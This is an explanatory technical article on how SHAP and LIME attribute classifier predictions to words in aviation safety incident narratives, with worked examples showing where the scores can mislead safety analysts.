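# SHAP and LIME explanations for classifiers of aviation safety reports: what they show analysts and where they mislead

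## Incident reports, the classifiers that sort them and what an explanation is for

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. When the model classifies text, both methods score each word by its contribution to the prediction. A set of these scores is called a feature attribution, and the methods are called post-hoc because a separate procedure computes the scores after training. In aviation, researchers have proposed using SHAP and LIME with safety report classifiers, which assign written incident reports to categories such as event type, cause or severity. The explanations are intended for safety analysts, often former pilots, controllers or mechanics, who read, code and follow up the reports.

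The classifiers work on incident narratives, the free-text accounts that accompany a report's coded fields (date, place, aircraft, weather and so on). *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports* (Abedin, Ng and Khan, 2014) includes a typical one from a pilot descending into Little Rock on instruments, through ice, rain and moderate turbulence. The autopilot and flight director kept failing, and the crew descended to 2,000 feet instead of stopping at 2,300. The pilot waits until near the end to mention a 13-hour day, a first officer with four hours' rest and no food for about seven hours. The coded fields of such a report cover what happened, but somebody has to read the narrative to find out why.

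### Where the narratives come from

The largest collection of voluntary reports is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers report to it in confidence, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waives penalties for many inadvertent violations that they report promptly. Intake now generally exceeds 10,000 reports a month and the total is over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a lighter month, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. The training data for a model built on a random sample of ASRS text would therefore contain a great deal of pilots' language and very little from controllers or mechanics.

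Airlines now forward most ASRS reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing to renew the collection, projects about 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own reporting programmes. Many of these are Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which a company runs jointly with the FAA for its employees. They vary greatly in size. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports on 1,458 events for one charter-industry programme.

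Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, write their narratives after examining wreckage, recorders and maintenance records. The agency then determines a probable cause. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives 1,357 aviation investigation reports for the year and more than 154,000 aviation accidents investigated since 1967. By contrast, NASA does not verify or validate what reporters write in ASRS narratives, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page.

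In Australia, anyone the law names as a responsible person must notify the Australian Transport Safety Bureau of accidents and incidents in writing within 72 hours. ATSB (2025) records 14,609 aviation notifications for 2024–25, which the bureau's staff processed into 4,433 occurrences. Some notifications are duplicates and others concern matters outside the reporting law, so counting notifications can overstate the number of events. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so the number of reports on a hazard is at best a lower bound on how often it occurs.

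### What analysts do with a report

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, give it an initial category and decide how much further attention it needs. If the report describes a hazard that someone could remove, they send an alert without identifying details to an organisation with the authority to act. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, for instance, the airport committed to enlarging a painted X and moving it closer to the runway edge. Alerts are rare compared with reports, and NASA issued 36 in February 2026.

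Analysts then combine reports of the same event into one record and select those that merit full analysis. An analyst codes each selected narrative using the ASRS taxonomy, a fixed scheme of categories, and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. After a final check on the coding, the record enters the public database and NASA destroys the original report. Looking for trends across records takes longer. One ASRS study has followed wake turbulence encounters since 2007, with quarterly reports on factors such as aircraft spacing and runway configuration.

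Few of the reports NASA receives enter the public ASRS database. In *Project AVIAN-S*, Hinson, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted 6,428 public reports of events in 2019, a year in which NASA received 107,879. Merging reports accounts for part of the gap, and analysts' selection accounts for much of the rest. A classifier trained on the public database therefore learns from reports that experts already found interesting. If an airline used it to screen all incoming reports, most of them would be of a kind that was scarce in the training data.

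Automation is appealing partly because NASA puts the contract cost of processing ASRS reports at roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report at the expected volume. Public commenters on the 2025 filing suggested using AI to process reports and large language models to summarise them, but one warned that any automated processing that could not guarantee anonymity would harm safety. NASA replied that it was considering "enhanced processing techniques", subject to resources. A classifier could help by proposing a category at screening, suggesting codes, finding earlier reports of the same kind or counting a category over time. Mistakes are more serious at screening, where a wrong category can mean that nobody looks closely at the report again, than in suggesting codes, where a wrong suggestion wastes a minute of an analyst's time.

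### Why expert coders disagree

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and competent people label the same narrative differently. For example, Abedin and colleagues labelled the Little Rock report using a list of 14 "shaping factors" that NASA researchers had drawn up. They found three: Physical Environment for the weather, Resource Deficiency for the faulty instruments and Duty Cycle for the long day without rest. The list also contains Physical Factors, whose definition includes being tired or fatigued. The pilot writes "we were tired", so a second coder could reasonably add that label.

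Besides overlapping, the definitions leave coders to judge how strong the evidence must be. Those of Attitude and Familiarity begin with "any indication of", so each coder must decide how faint an indication can be. Duty Cycle calls for "a strong indication", and coders may differ on what counts as strong. The narrative is also one person's account of an event, and its writer may not know the cause. A former controller and a former captain will then draw on different experience to infer it.

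Hinson and colleagues encountered the problem in a set of 17,386 ASRS reports. Specialists at their consultancy, Fort Hill Group, had attached 61,680 human-factors labels to the reports, about 3.5 per report, and had marked the passage that justified each label. Sometimes the same passage supported two labels. If the model predicted one of them for a row that carried the other, the prediction counted as an error, even though a specialist had given the same passage that label elsewhere in the data. The team switched to a more lenient measure, under which a prediction is correct if the target label is among the model's nine highest-ranked, and reported 89–97% on held-out data. That range is hard to compare with ordinary accuracy, especially because the model received passages of about 25 words that people had already cut out of narratives of about 400.

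Random disagreement between coders blurs the boundary a model can learn, but if the disagreement is systematic, the model learns the habits of whoever labeled its training data. If one coder applies Physical Factors whenever the word "tired" appears, a model trained on that coder's labels will do the same and will score well against them. If two careful coders agree on a category 80% of the time, a classifier that matches one of them 95% of the time has learned that coder's habits along with the category's meaning. Even a perfect explanation of the model's output would therefore still be an explanation of how it imitates a coder.

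### From narrative to probability

The simplest text classifier starts from word counts. It turns a narrative into a long list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary, and ignores word order. For each category it holds a weight $w_j$ for every word $j$ and a constant $b$, all of which training adjusts to fit the labelled examples. With $x_j$ as the count of word $j$, the score and the probability are

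$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An invented example for the Duty Cycle category uses a constant of −3 and weights of 1.5 for "tired", 0.9 for "rest" and zero for every other word. The Little Rock narrative contains "tired" once and "rest" twice, so $z = -3 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3$ and the probability is 0.57. Without "tired", it would be 0.23. Many systems replace the raw count with a TF-IDF value, which multiplies the count by the logarithm of the total number of reports divided by the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every report, as "aircraft" might, then counts for almost nothing.

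This model needs no separate explanation method. Each word's contribution to the score is its weight times its count, and an analyst can read the whole sum off a page. Its weakness is that "the captain was tired, the first officer was not" and "the first officer was tired, the captain was not" are the same input. Abedin and colleagues trained a close relative, the support vector machine, on single words, word pairs and a list of cause-related phrases. They reached an F-measure of about 54% on the 14 factors. (The F-measure, or F1, combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds.)

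Most recent work uses transformers, of which BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is the standard example. BERT splits the narrative into words and word fragments and turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In the base version, twelve layers then revise every vector by mixing in information from the others, in proportions that the model computes for each text. By the last layer, the vector for "tired" depends on who was tired and whether "not" appeared nearby. A final linear step, much like the formula above, converts a summary vector into one score per category. If the categories exclude one another, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If a report can belong to several categories, each score is converted into a probability separately.

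BERT's developers originally trained it to guess missing words in general English, which differs from the language of incident narratives. About 40% of the 15,454 distinct words that Hinson and colleagues found in their narratives were missing from a standard dictionary, and these were mostly acronyms, jargon and misspellings. Aviation-BERT, developed at Georgia Tech, addresses this with further training on ASRS and NTSB text. The extra training helps the model handle aviation language but doesn't make it easier to interpret, because none of the roughly 110 million adjustable numbers in BERT's base version is the weight of a particular word, such as "tired".

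A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on a rare category. *Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Aviation Safety Incidents* (2025) compares three models on 53,273 ATSB records from 2013 to 2023, sorted by injury level into Nil, Minor, Serious and Fatal. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence, classified 99.01% of the test reports correctly. For Minor injuries, its precision was 0.75 and its F1 was 0.73, and its recall of 0.72 means it missed more than a quarter of those reports. These errors barely lower the overall accuracy because Nil reports make up most of the data.

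BERT scored 1.00 on every measure in every class after three passes through the training data. But after two more passes its accuracy fell to 0.976, below the LSTM's, which suggests that the perfect score depended on when training stopped. Injury level is also easier to classify than cause, because a summary that mentions a fatally injured pilot nearly states the label, and experts have little to disagree about.

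### What an explanation is for

People ask for explanations of such models for at least three purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

An analyst screening a report has to accept or override the category the classifier suggests. The analyst needs an explanation of that one prediction that is short enough to read during screening and helps them recognize a wrong suggestion. A safety manager deciding whether to install the classifier needs to know how it behaves over thousands of reports, and in particular whether it relies on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on the category. For example, if crews based in Little Rock had filed most of the fatigue reports, the classifier might treat that airport's code as evidence of fatigue. A manager who read explanations for only a handful of reports could easily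 miss this.

A researcher who wants to learn about the hazards themselves may treat high-scoring words as clues to what causes incidents. This is the most ambitious use of an explanation, because the researcher has to reason from the model to the labels, from the labels to the reports, and from the reports to what happens in flight. The explanation can support only the first step. Coders' habits, unverified narratives and voluntary reporting weaken the other two, however good the explanation is.

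Faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model used, is easily confused with plausibility, how reasonable it looks to a person. Highlighting "tired" in the Little Rock report is a highly plausible explanation of Duty Cycle. But if the model responded to the airport code, the explanation is unfaithful and hides the shortcut from the analyst, the only person placed to notice it. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look odd, which helps the analyst see that something is wrong.

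Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. Trust is an analyst's willingness to go along with the classifier without checking everything. A classifier is trustworthy if its outputs are right often enough, and for sound enough reasons, to deserve that willingness. A safety office needs appropriate reliance from its analysts, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance.

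Explanations can increase an analyst's trust in a classifier while making their reliance on it less appropriate. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reports, 90 of them correctly. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 85 of the correct labels and 4 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 6 wrong ones, so 91 reports are handled properly. With explanations, the analyst accepts 87 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. The analyst now accepts 96 labels instead of 89, and would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, but handles only 88 reports properly and accepts more than twice as many wrong labels.

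### The case for SHAP and LIME

In *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety*, Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues (2025) review 34 papers and recommend SHAP and LIME for explaining deep learning models that analyse safety reports. They regard manual analysis as slow and prone to subjective judgement, and they credit deep learning with better classification and better identification of causes. But they say the models are complex and hard to interpret, while transparency is critical for "gaining stakeholders' trust and facilitating model adoption". SHAP and LIME can show people the factors behind a model's outputs, "thereby improving transparency, and fostering trust", and they expect this to help safety analysts interpret the model and make decisions.

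SHAP and LIME are appealing because they can work on a classifier that nobody can read directly, such as BERT, and they present their results using the words of the report, which analysts already work with. An airline could add them to a model it already owns without retraining it.

However, the argument depends on four claims, any of which could be false: that the word scores reflect what the model used, that analysts read them correctly, that correct reading leads to better decisions, and that trust rises because decisions improve and not because the highlighted words look sensible. Nanyonga and colleagues cite no study of SHAP or LIME to support either recommendation. They also do not define trust, so it is unclear whether they expect analysts to accept the classifier more readily or to catch more of its mistakes.

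## How LIME and SHAP compute a score for each word

LIME and SHAP both run the classifier on altered copies of a report, called perturbations, in which some words are missing. They then use the outputs to estimate how much each word contributed to the classification. They differ in how heavily they weight each copy and in how they turn the outputs into scores.

In an invented example, a classifier estimates the probability that the report "no smoke in cabin" belongs in the category "smoke or fumes". The word "in" stays in every version of the text, and the other three words can each be present or absent. This makes eight versions, few enough to check by hand.

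| Words present, besides "in" | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 |
| smoke | 0.80 |
| cabin | 0.20 |
| no, smoke | 0.30 |
| no, cabin | 0.20 |
| smoke, cabin | 0.90 |
| no, smoke, cabin (the full report) | 0.40 |

"Cabin" adds 0.10 wherever it appears. "Smoke" adds 0.70 if "no" is absent but only 0.20 if "no" is present. "No" has no effect without "smoke" and takes off 0.50 with it. If $n$, $s$ and $c$ equal 1 when "no", "smoke" and "cabin" are present and 0 when they are absent, one formula reproduces all eight rows:

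$$f = 0.10 + 0.70\,s + 0.10\,c - 0.50\,ns.$$

The last term is an interaction, an effect that two words have only together. A list with one score per word has no entry for it, so each method has to put the −0.50 elsewhere.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one report

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME on the idea that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that imitates the classifier $f$ near the report $x$:

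$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

$G$ is the set of simple models allowed. The local loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, and $\pi_x$ makes mistakes on copies close to the original report count for more. $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For text, $g$ is a linear model whose inputs record only whether each word is present (1) or absent (0), and the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

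$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the report and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. The penalty is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise, so the analyst never sees more than $K$ words.

LIME first makes altered copies of the report. For each one, it picks a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, the number of distinct words in the report, and deletes $s$ words at random. All values of $s$ are equally likely, so the average copy loses about half of the report's vocabulary. LIME then runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability it assigns to the category.

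Next, each copy gets a weight that depends only on the share of words it has lost. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, write it, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the copies get less like the original. At the default width of 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine-tenths gets 0.02. The neighbourhood is therefore a large one, in which a narrative with half its words missing still has considerable influence on the scores.

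Finally, LIME fits the linear model and displays its largest coefficients as a bar chart or as highlighting on the text. A positive coefficient means the word raised the category's probability. According to LIME's documentation, the released code by default uses 5,000 copies, shows 10 words and fits by ridge regression, a form of least squares that slightly shrinks the coefficients. The documentation gives the kernel width as 25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. To choose which words to show, Ribeiro and colleagues used the lasso in the original paper, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero. The released code instead fits all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients, or adds words one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer.

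The classifier has to run on all 5,000 copies to produce each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in under three seconds on a laptop with a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but a transformer is much slower. Explaining every report that reaches ASRS would take at least 50 million runs a month.

Two other LIME defaults matter for incident narratives. The code splits text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "25L/7R" becomes two words, and "didn't" becomes "didn" and "t". It also deletes all copies of a word together, so both instances of "was" in "the captain was tired, the first officer was not" share one score. Another setting scores each position separately and replaces deleted words with a placeholder. LIME's documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. BERT uses word order, so the default is the wrong setting for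 it.

Word scores can quickly expose a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that one prediction depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier of incident reports could similarly rely on an airline's report template, and its accuracy on reports from that airline would not reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could use such explanations to choose between classifiers and repair them.

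### How the choice of copies changes the scores

The smoke report has only eight versions, so a linear model can be fitted to all of them. If every version has equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "smoke" that is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. "Cabin" gets +0.10 and "no" gets −0.25.

The fitted model's intercept is 0.225, so it predicts 0.225 + 0.45 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.525 for the full report, while the classifier outputs 0.40. No choice of coefficients would remove the errors, because a linear model cannot make "no" matter only next to "smoke". LIME does calculate $R^2$, the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces, which is 0.81 here. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind, which a list of highlighted words leaves out.

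Now suppose the fit uses only the full report and the three versions with one word deleted, which is roughly what a very narrow kernel would do. Deleting "no" raises the output from 0.40 to 0.90, while deleting "smoke" lowers it to 0.20 and deleting "cabin" to 0.30. The coefficients are therefore −0.50 for "no", +0.20 for "smoke" and +0.10 for "cabin". The most important word has changed from "smoke" to "no", though the classifier and the report are the same.

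LIME's default kernel and sampling scheme give a third set of scores, shown here for a large number of copies.

| Versions that the fit uses | no | smoke | cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally weighted | −0.25 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| Full report and single deletions | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| LIME's default sampling and weights | −0.29 | +0.41 | +0.19 |

"Cabin" scores +0.19, even though it adds exactly 0.10 in every version, because the default scheme gives most of the weight to copies with two words left. If "cabin" is one of the two, "no" and "smoke" cannot both be present, so the fit attributes the avoided cancellation to "cabin". This distortion is large because the text is so short, and it would be slight in a long narrative.

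The first two rows of the table measure different things. Single deletions show what would happen to the score if one word were missing from this particular sentence, which may well be what an analyst wants to know when asking why a report was flagged. The equal-weight fit averages a word's effect over different contexts, including the fragments "smoke in" and "no in", which no pilot would write. Both are calculated correctly, but an analyst who sees only a bar chart can't tell which of the two it shows.

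### What mathematicians have proved about LIME on text

A reasonable test of an explanation method is to run it on models whose workings are already known. Mardaoui and Garreau did this mathematically for LIME's default text procedure, leaving out only the step that selects which words to show. They first proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, so two runs with enough copies will give nearly the same scores.

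Apart from constant factors, the number of copies that their theorem requires grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width, the exponential alone is about $3 \times 10^{69}$, but the code draws only 5,000 copies, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an ordinary run. However, when they ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, the scores clustered closely around the values the theory predicts.

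Those predicted values are sensible for simple models. For a linear classifier on TF-IDF inputs, the score of word $j$ is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \phi_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the classifier's own weight for the word and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the report. The factor of 1.36 comes from a side effect of deletion. This version of TF-IDF scales each text to a fixed length, so removing some words inflates the values of those that remain. It inflates them all by about the same amount, which leaves the ranking intact. An analyst with a simple linear classifier would thus learn from LIME roughly what the weights already show.

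Mardaoui and Garreau also studied small decision trees, such as a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives high scores to the words in the rule and scores close to zero to the rest. If a rule needs two words together, LIME gives both the same score, which they approximate as about half the joint effect for a long text and a wide kernel. LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so its explanation of a random forest, which averages trees, is the average of the trees' explanations.

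Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose LIME's kernel width, and the choice can change even the sign of a word's score. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. An analyst would read the same word as evidence against the category at the smaller width and as evidence for it at the larger.

These results concern models simple enough to understand without LIME. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed a classifier closer to BERT, with a single layer of attention, the mechanism transformers use to mix information between words. In their analysis, LIME replaces a deleted word with an "unknown word" token. They proved that, for long texts, a word's score is approximately proportional to the difference between what the word contributes to the output and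 what the token would contribute in the same position. A word therefore scores near zero if the two contributions are similar, even if both are large. Their proof covers only one layer, and they warn that the approximation errors could build up over several.

### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

SHAP's formula comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players who earn a sum together should divide it fairly, given what every smaller group could have earned. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat a model's inputs, which are words in a text classifier, as the players and its output as the earnings.

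A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added to a report being built from nothing, one word at a time. The change depends on which words are already there, so the average covers all possible orders of adding the words.

The three words in the smoke report can be added in six orders. "Smoke" comes before "no" in three of them and raises the classifier's output by 0.70 each time. In the other three, it comes after "no" and raises the output by 0.20. Its value is the average, 0.45. "No" has no effect when it comes before "smoke" and lowers the output by 0.50 when it comes after, so its value is −0.25. "Cabin" raises the output by 0.10 in every order, so its value is 0.10. The three values sum to 0.30, which is the output for the full report (0.40) minus the output for a report with none of the words (0.10).

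Many orders share the same set of earlier words, so the formula groups them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the full set of $M$ words, $S$ is any subset of $F$ that leaves out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the $M$ words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. With three words, the fraction is 1/3 if $S$ is empty, 1/6 if $S$ has one word, and 1/3 if $S$ has two.

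The appeal of this formula is that no other way of sharing out the output satisfies four conditions. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, list them as efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words.
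- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. Their *local accuracy* is the same as efficiency, and *missingness* means that an absent input gets no credit. *Consistency* means that a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. They note that LIME also explains a prediction as a constant plus one number per word. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so it must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency. The equal-weight fit to the smoke report violates local accuracy, since its numbers add up to 0.525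 but the prediction is 0.40.

The axioms describe fair division, which does not settle how well they suit explanation. Lundberg and Lee offer some evidence on this. They asked 30 people recruited online to divide the credit for a sickness score, which is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both and 0 if the patient has neither. For a score of 2, the most common answer matched SHAP's, which gives each symptom +1. Yet if a patient already has one symptom, adding the other lowers the score by 3. The participants knew the rule and only had to divide the result, but someone who saw just the two scores of +1 would probably conclude that each symptom makes the patient sicker.

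### From every subset to a number of runs a computer can manage

An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and $M$ words have $2^M$ subsets. Three words need 8 runs of the model, and 20 words need about a million. The passages that Hinson and colleagues took from ASRS narratives are about 25 words long and would need about 33 million. A whole narrative of 400 words would need around $10^{120}$, far more than any computer could perform, so every SHAP explanation of a real report is an approximation.

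The most direct approximation draws orders at random and averages over those. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear model to altered copies, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the fit gives Shapley values. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the copy with no words and to the full text, so its fit must match the model exactly at both. In a ten-word text, a copy that keeps one word or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014. The weights are symmetric because a word's Shapley value depends as much on its effect alone as on its effect in the full text. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall as more words are removed.

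For the smoke report, the six versions between the two extremes each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives +0.45, +0.10 and −0.25. The plain equal-weight fit happened to give the same scores because the words in this example interact only in pairs. If an effect depended on three words together, SHAP would give each word a third of it, but an equal-weight fit to all the versions would give each a quarter.

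When the number of model runs is limited, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the copies. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP, random orders and LIME on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than random orders to come close to the Shapley values. LIME's scores could settle on values clearly different from the Shapley values, so drawing more samples would not make LIME and KernelSHAP agree.

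For long texts, the SHAP software offers the partition method, which arranges the pieces of the text in a tree. The method first treats the report as two large blocks and divides the classifier's output between them. It then divides each block's share between two smaller blocks, and continues down the tree. According to SHAP's documentation, with a balanced tree the number of model runs needed for a complete calculation grows quadratically with the length of the text instead of exponentially, so a 400-word narrative needs on the order of 160,000 runs. That is still a lot for one report, and users generally stop the calculation much earlier.

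The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that takes the grouping into account. The two are identical for a linear model and for the smoke report, but they can differ if three or more words matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier responded to "loss of separation" only when all three words were present. Shapley values would give each word a third of the effect. If the tree put "loss" and "of" in one block, the partition method would give "separation" half and the other two words a quarter each. An analyst might think "separation" is the most important word, when the difference comes from the shape of the tree.

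### What it means for a word to be missing

The Shapley formula requires $f(S)$, the classifier's output for a report that contains only the words in $S$. A classifier needs a complete input, so someone has to choose what replaces the missing words. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output over all inputs that share the known features. The starting point, or base value, is the model's average output when no features are known. For text, computing $f(S)$ would mean averaging over all plausible reports that contain the words in $S$, which is hardly practical.

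For text, SHAP replaces each hidden piece with the mask token of the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. If the tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP inserts an ellipsis. It can collapse a run of hidden pieces into a single mask. SHAP uses one masked text for each set of words and does no averaging. By default, LIME deletes the hidden words and closes the gap.

Whether a word is deleted or masked can change the scores. With "smoke" deleted, the report becomes "no in cabin", and the classifier's output is 0.20. With a mask in its place, a model such as BERT can detect that something is missing between "no" and "in cabin". Suppose this raised the output to 0.32 and left the other seven outputs unchanged. The score for "smoke" would fall from +0.45 to +0.41, "no" would move from −0.25 to −0.23, and "cabin" would rise from +0.10 to +0.12. Both methods also produce text unlike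 anything in the training data, which can harm an explanation in ways that are not visible in the formulas.

The base value then becomes the model's output for a report with everything masked, which is 0.10 in the example. It is not the proportion of reports in the category, though the two are easily confused, and it can vary from one report to the next. In the demonstration for SHAP's *text plot*, a sentiment classifier scores film reviews. Its base values correspond to about a 10% probability of being positive for three of the reviews and 33% for a fourth, perhaps because the masked texts differ in length. The same score can thus mean different things in two reports, because the scores explain changes from different base values.

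Scores also depend on the units of the output. LIME's text explainer uses probabilities, while the SHAP demonstration uses log-odds, the scale of the score $z$ that a logistic function converts into a probability. In the Duty Cycle example from the previous section, "tired" added 1.5 to $z$ and the two uses of "rest" added 1.8, whatever else the report contained. With missing words counted as zero, SHAP would return those same numbers on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, "tired" adds 0.14 by itself but 0.34 once "rest" is present, and the Shapley values are +0.24 for "tired" and +0.29 for "rest". The words interact only because the logistic function converts their sum into a probability. A safety office that compares a SHAP chart with a LIME chart should first check that both use the same scale.

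### From pieces of words to words

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a general-purpose tokenizer is likely to split the acronyms in incident narratives. SHAP scores each token, and the display adds up the scores within a word. In the film demonstration, "lovable" consists of two tokens and appears with their total, +2.385 in log-odds. If a tokenizer split a navigation acronym into three tokens with scores of +0.20, −0.05 and +0.10, the analyst would want to see +0.25 for the acronym rather than separate scores for three meaningless fragments.

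Adding the scores of a word's fragments keeps the overall sum correct, but it does not always give the score the word would have received as a single unit, because the ordinary Shapley calculation includes copies of the text in which only part of the word is hidden. The partition method avoids this if its tree keeps the fragments together, because their total then equals the word's score as a single unit. LIME deletes words while the model reads tokens, and Lopardo and colleagues leave the effect of that mismatch as an open question.

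SHAP also displays much larger blocks of text as single units if the partition method stops before dividing them. In one of the film reviews, a block of 82 tokens has a single score of +1.306. It runs from "The scramble to survive financially" through an episode in which a student tries to burn down a school, and the display doesn't show which part mattered. An explanation of a 400-word incident narrative could contain several such blocks, and an analyst would have to run the calculation for longer to find out which phrase had triggered a category.

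### Where the joint effect goes

SHAP splits the −0.50 interaction between "no" and "smoke" equally. Without the interaction, "smoke" would have scored +0.70 and "no" would have scored zero, so their SHAP scores are +0.45 and −0.25. The equal-weight linear fit gives the same split. The fit to single deletions includes the full −0.50 in each word's score. Its intercept offsets this double counting by rising to 0.60, although the model's output is 0.10 when every word is removed.

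An analyst cannot work back from the SHAP scores to the probabilities that produced them. A second classifier could give 0.10 for no words, 0.00 for "no", 0.70 for "smoke", 0.20 for "cabin", 0.30 for "no" with "smoke", 0.10 for "no" with "cabin", 0.80 for "smoke" with "cabin" and 0.40 for the full report. In this model "no" lowers the probability even when "smoke" is absent. Its SHAP scores are still −0.25 for "no", +0.45 for "smoke" and +0.10 for "cabin", with the same base value of 0.10, so its chart would look identical to the first classifier's. The first classifier has learned that "no" cancels "smoke", whereas the second partly treats "no" as evidence against the category wherever it appears.

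Aviation categories often depend on word combinations other than negation. For example, "altitude" may matter because "deviation" follows it, and "fuel" because "low" precedes it. The usual LIME chart or a chart of single-word SHAP scores can show that both words in such a pair were involved, but not that the prediction depended on the combination.

Software can partly remedy this in two ways. The SHAP display automatically merges small groups of tokens that interact strongly. If it merged "no smoke", the analyst would see that phrase with +0.20 and "cabin" with +0.10. This is easier to interpret than the separate scores, but it hides that the +0.20 combines a large positive effect with a large negative one. Other software calculates interactions explicitly. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* demonstrates a network diagram in which links between words show how they strengthen or weaken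 each other. For the smoke report, scores of this kind would be +0.70 for "smoke", +0.10 for "cabin", 0 for "no" and −0.50 for the pair "no" and "smoke". The nonzero scores are the coefficients of the formula that generated the example. But a report with 200 distinct words has 19,900 pairs, which is too many to read, so the software has to leave most of them out.

### Charts for the whole model

A safety manager who wants to know how a classifier behaves in general can combine the explanations of many reports. The usual SHAP chart shows one bar per word, and its length is the average size of the word's score with the sign removed. For $N$ reports,

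$$I_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \bigl|\phi_w(r)\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_w(r)$ is the score of word $w$ in report $r$, or zero if the report does not contain it. SHAP's demonstration uses the sum instead of the average, which changes the scale of the chart but not the order of the words.

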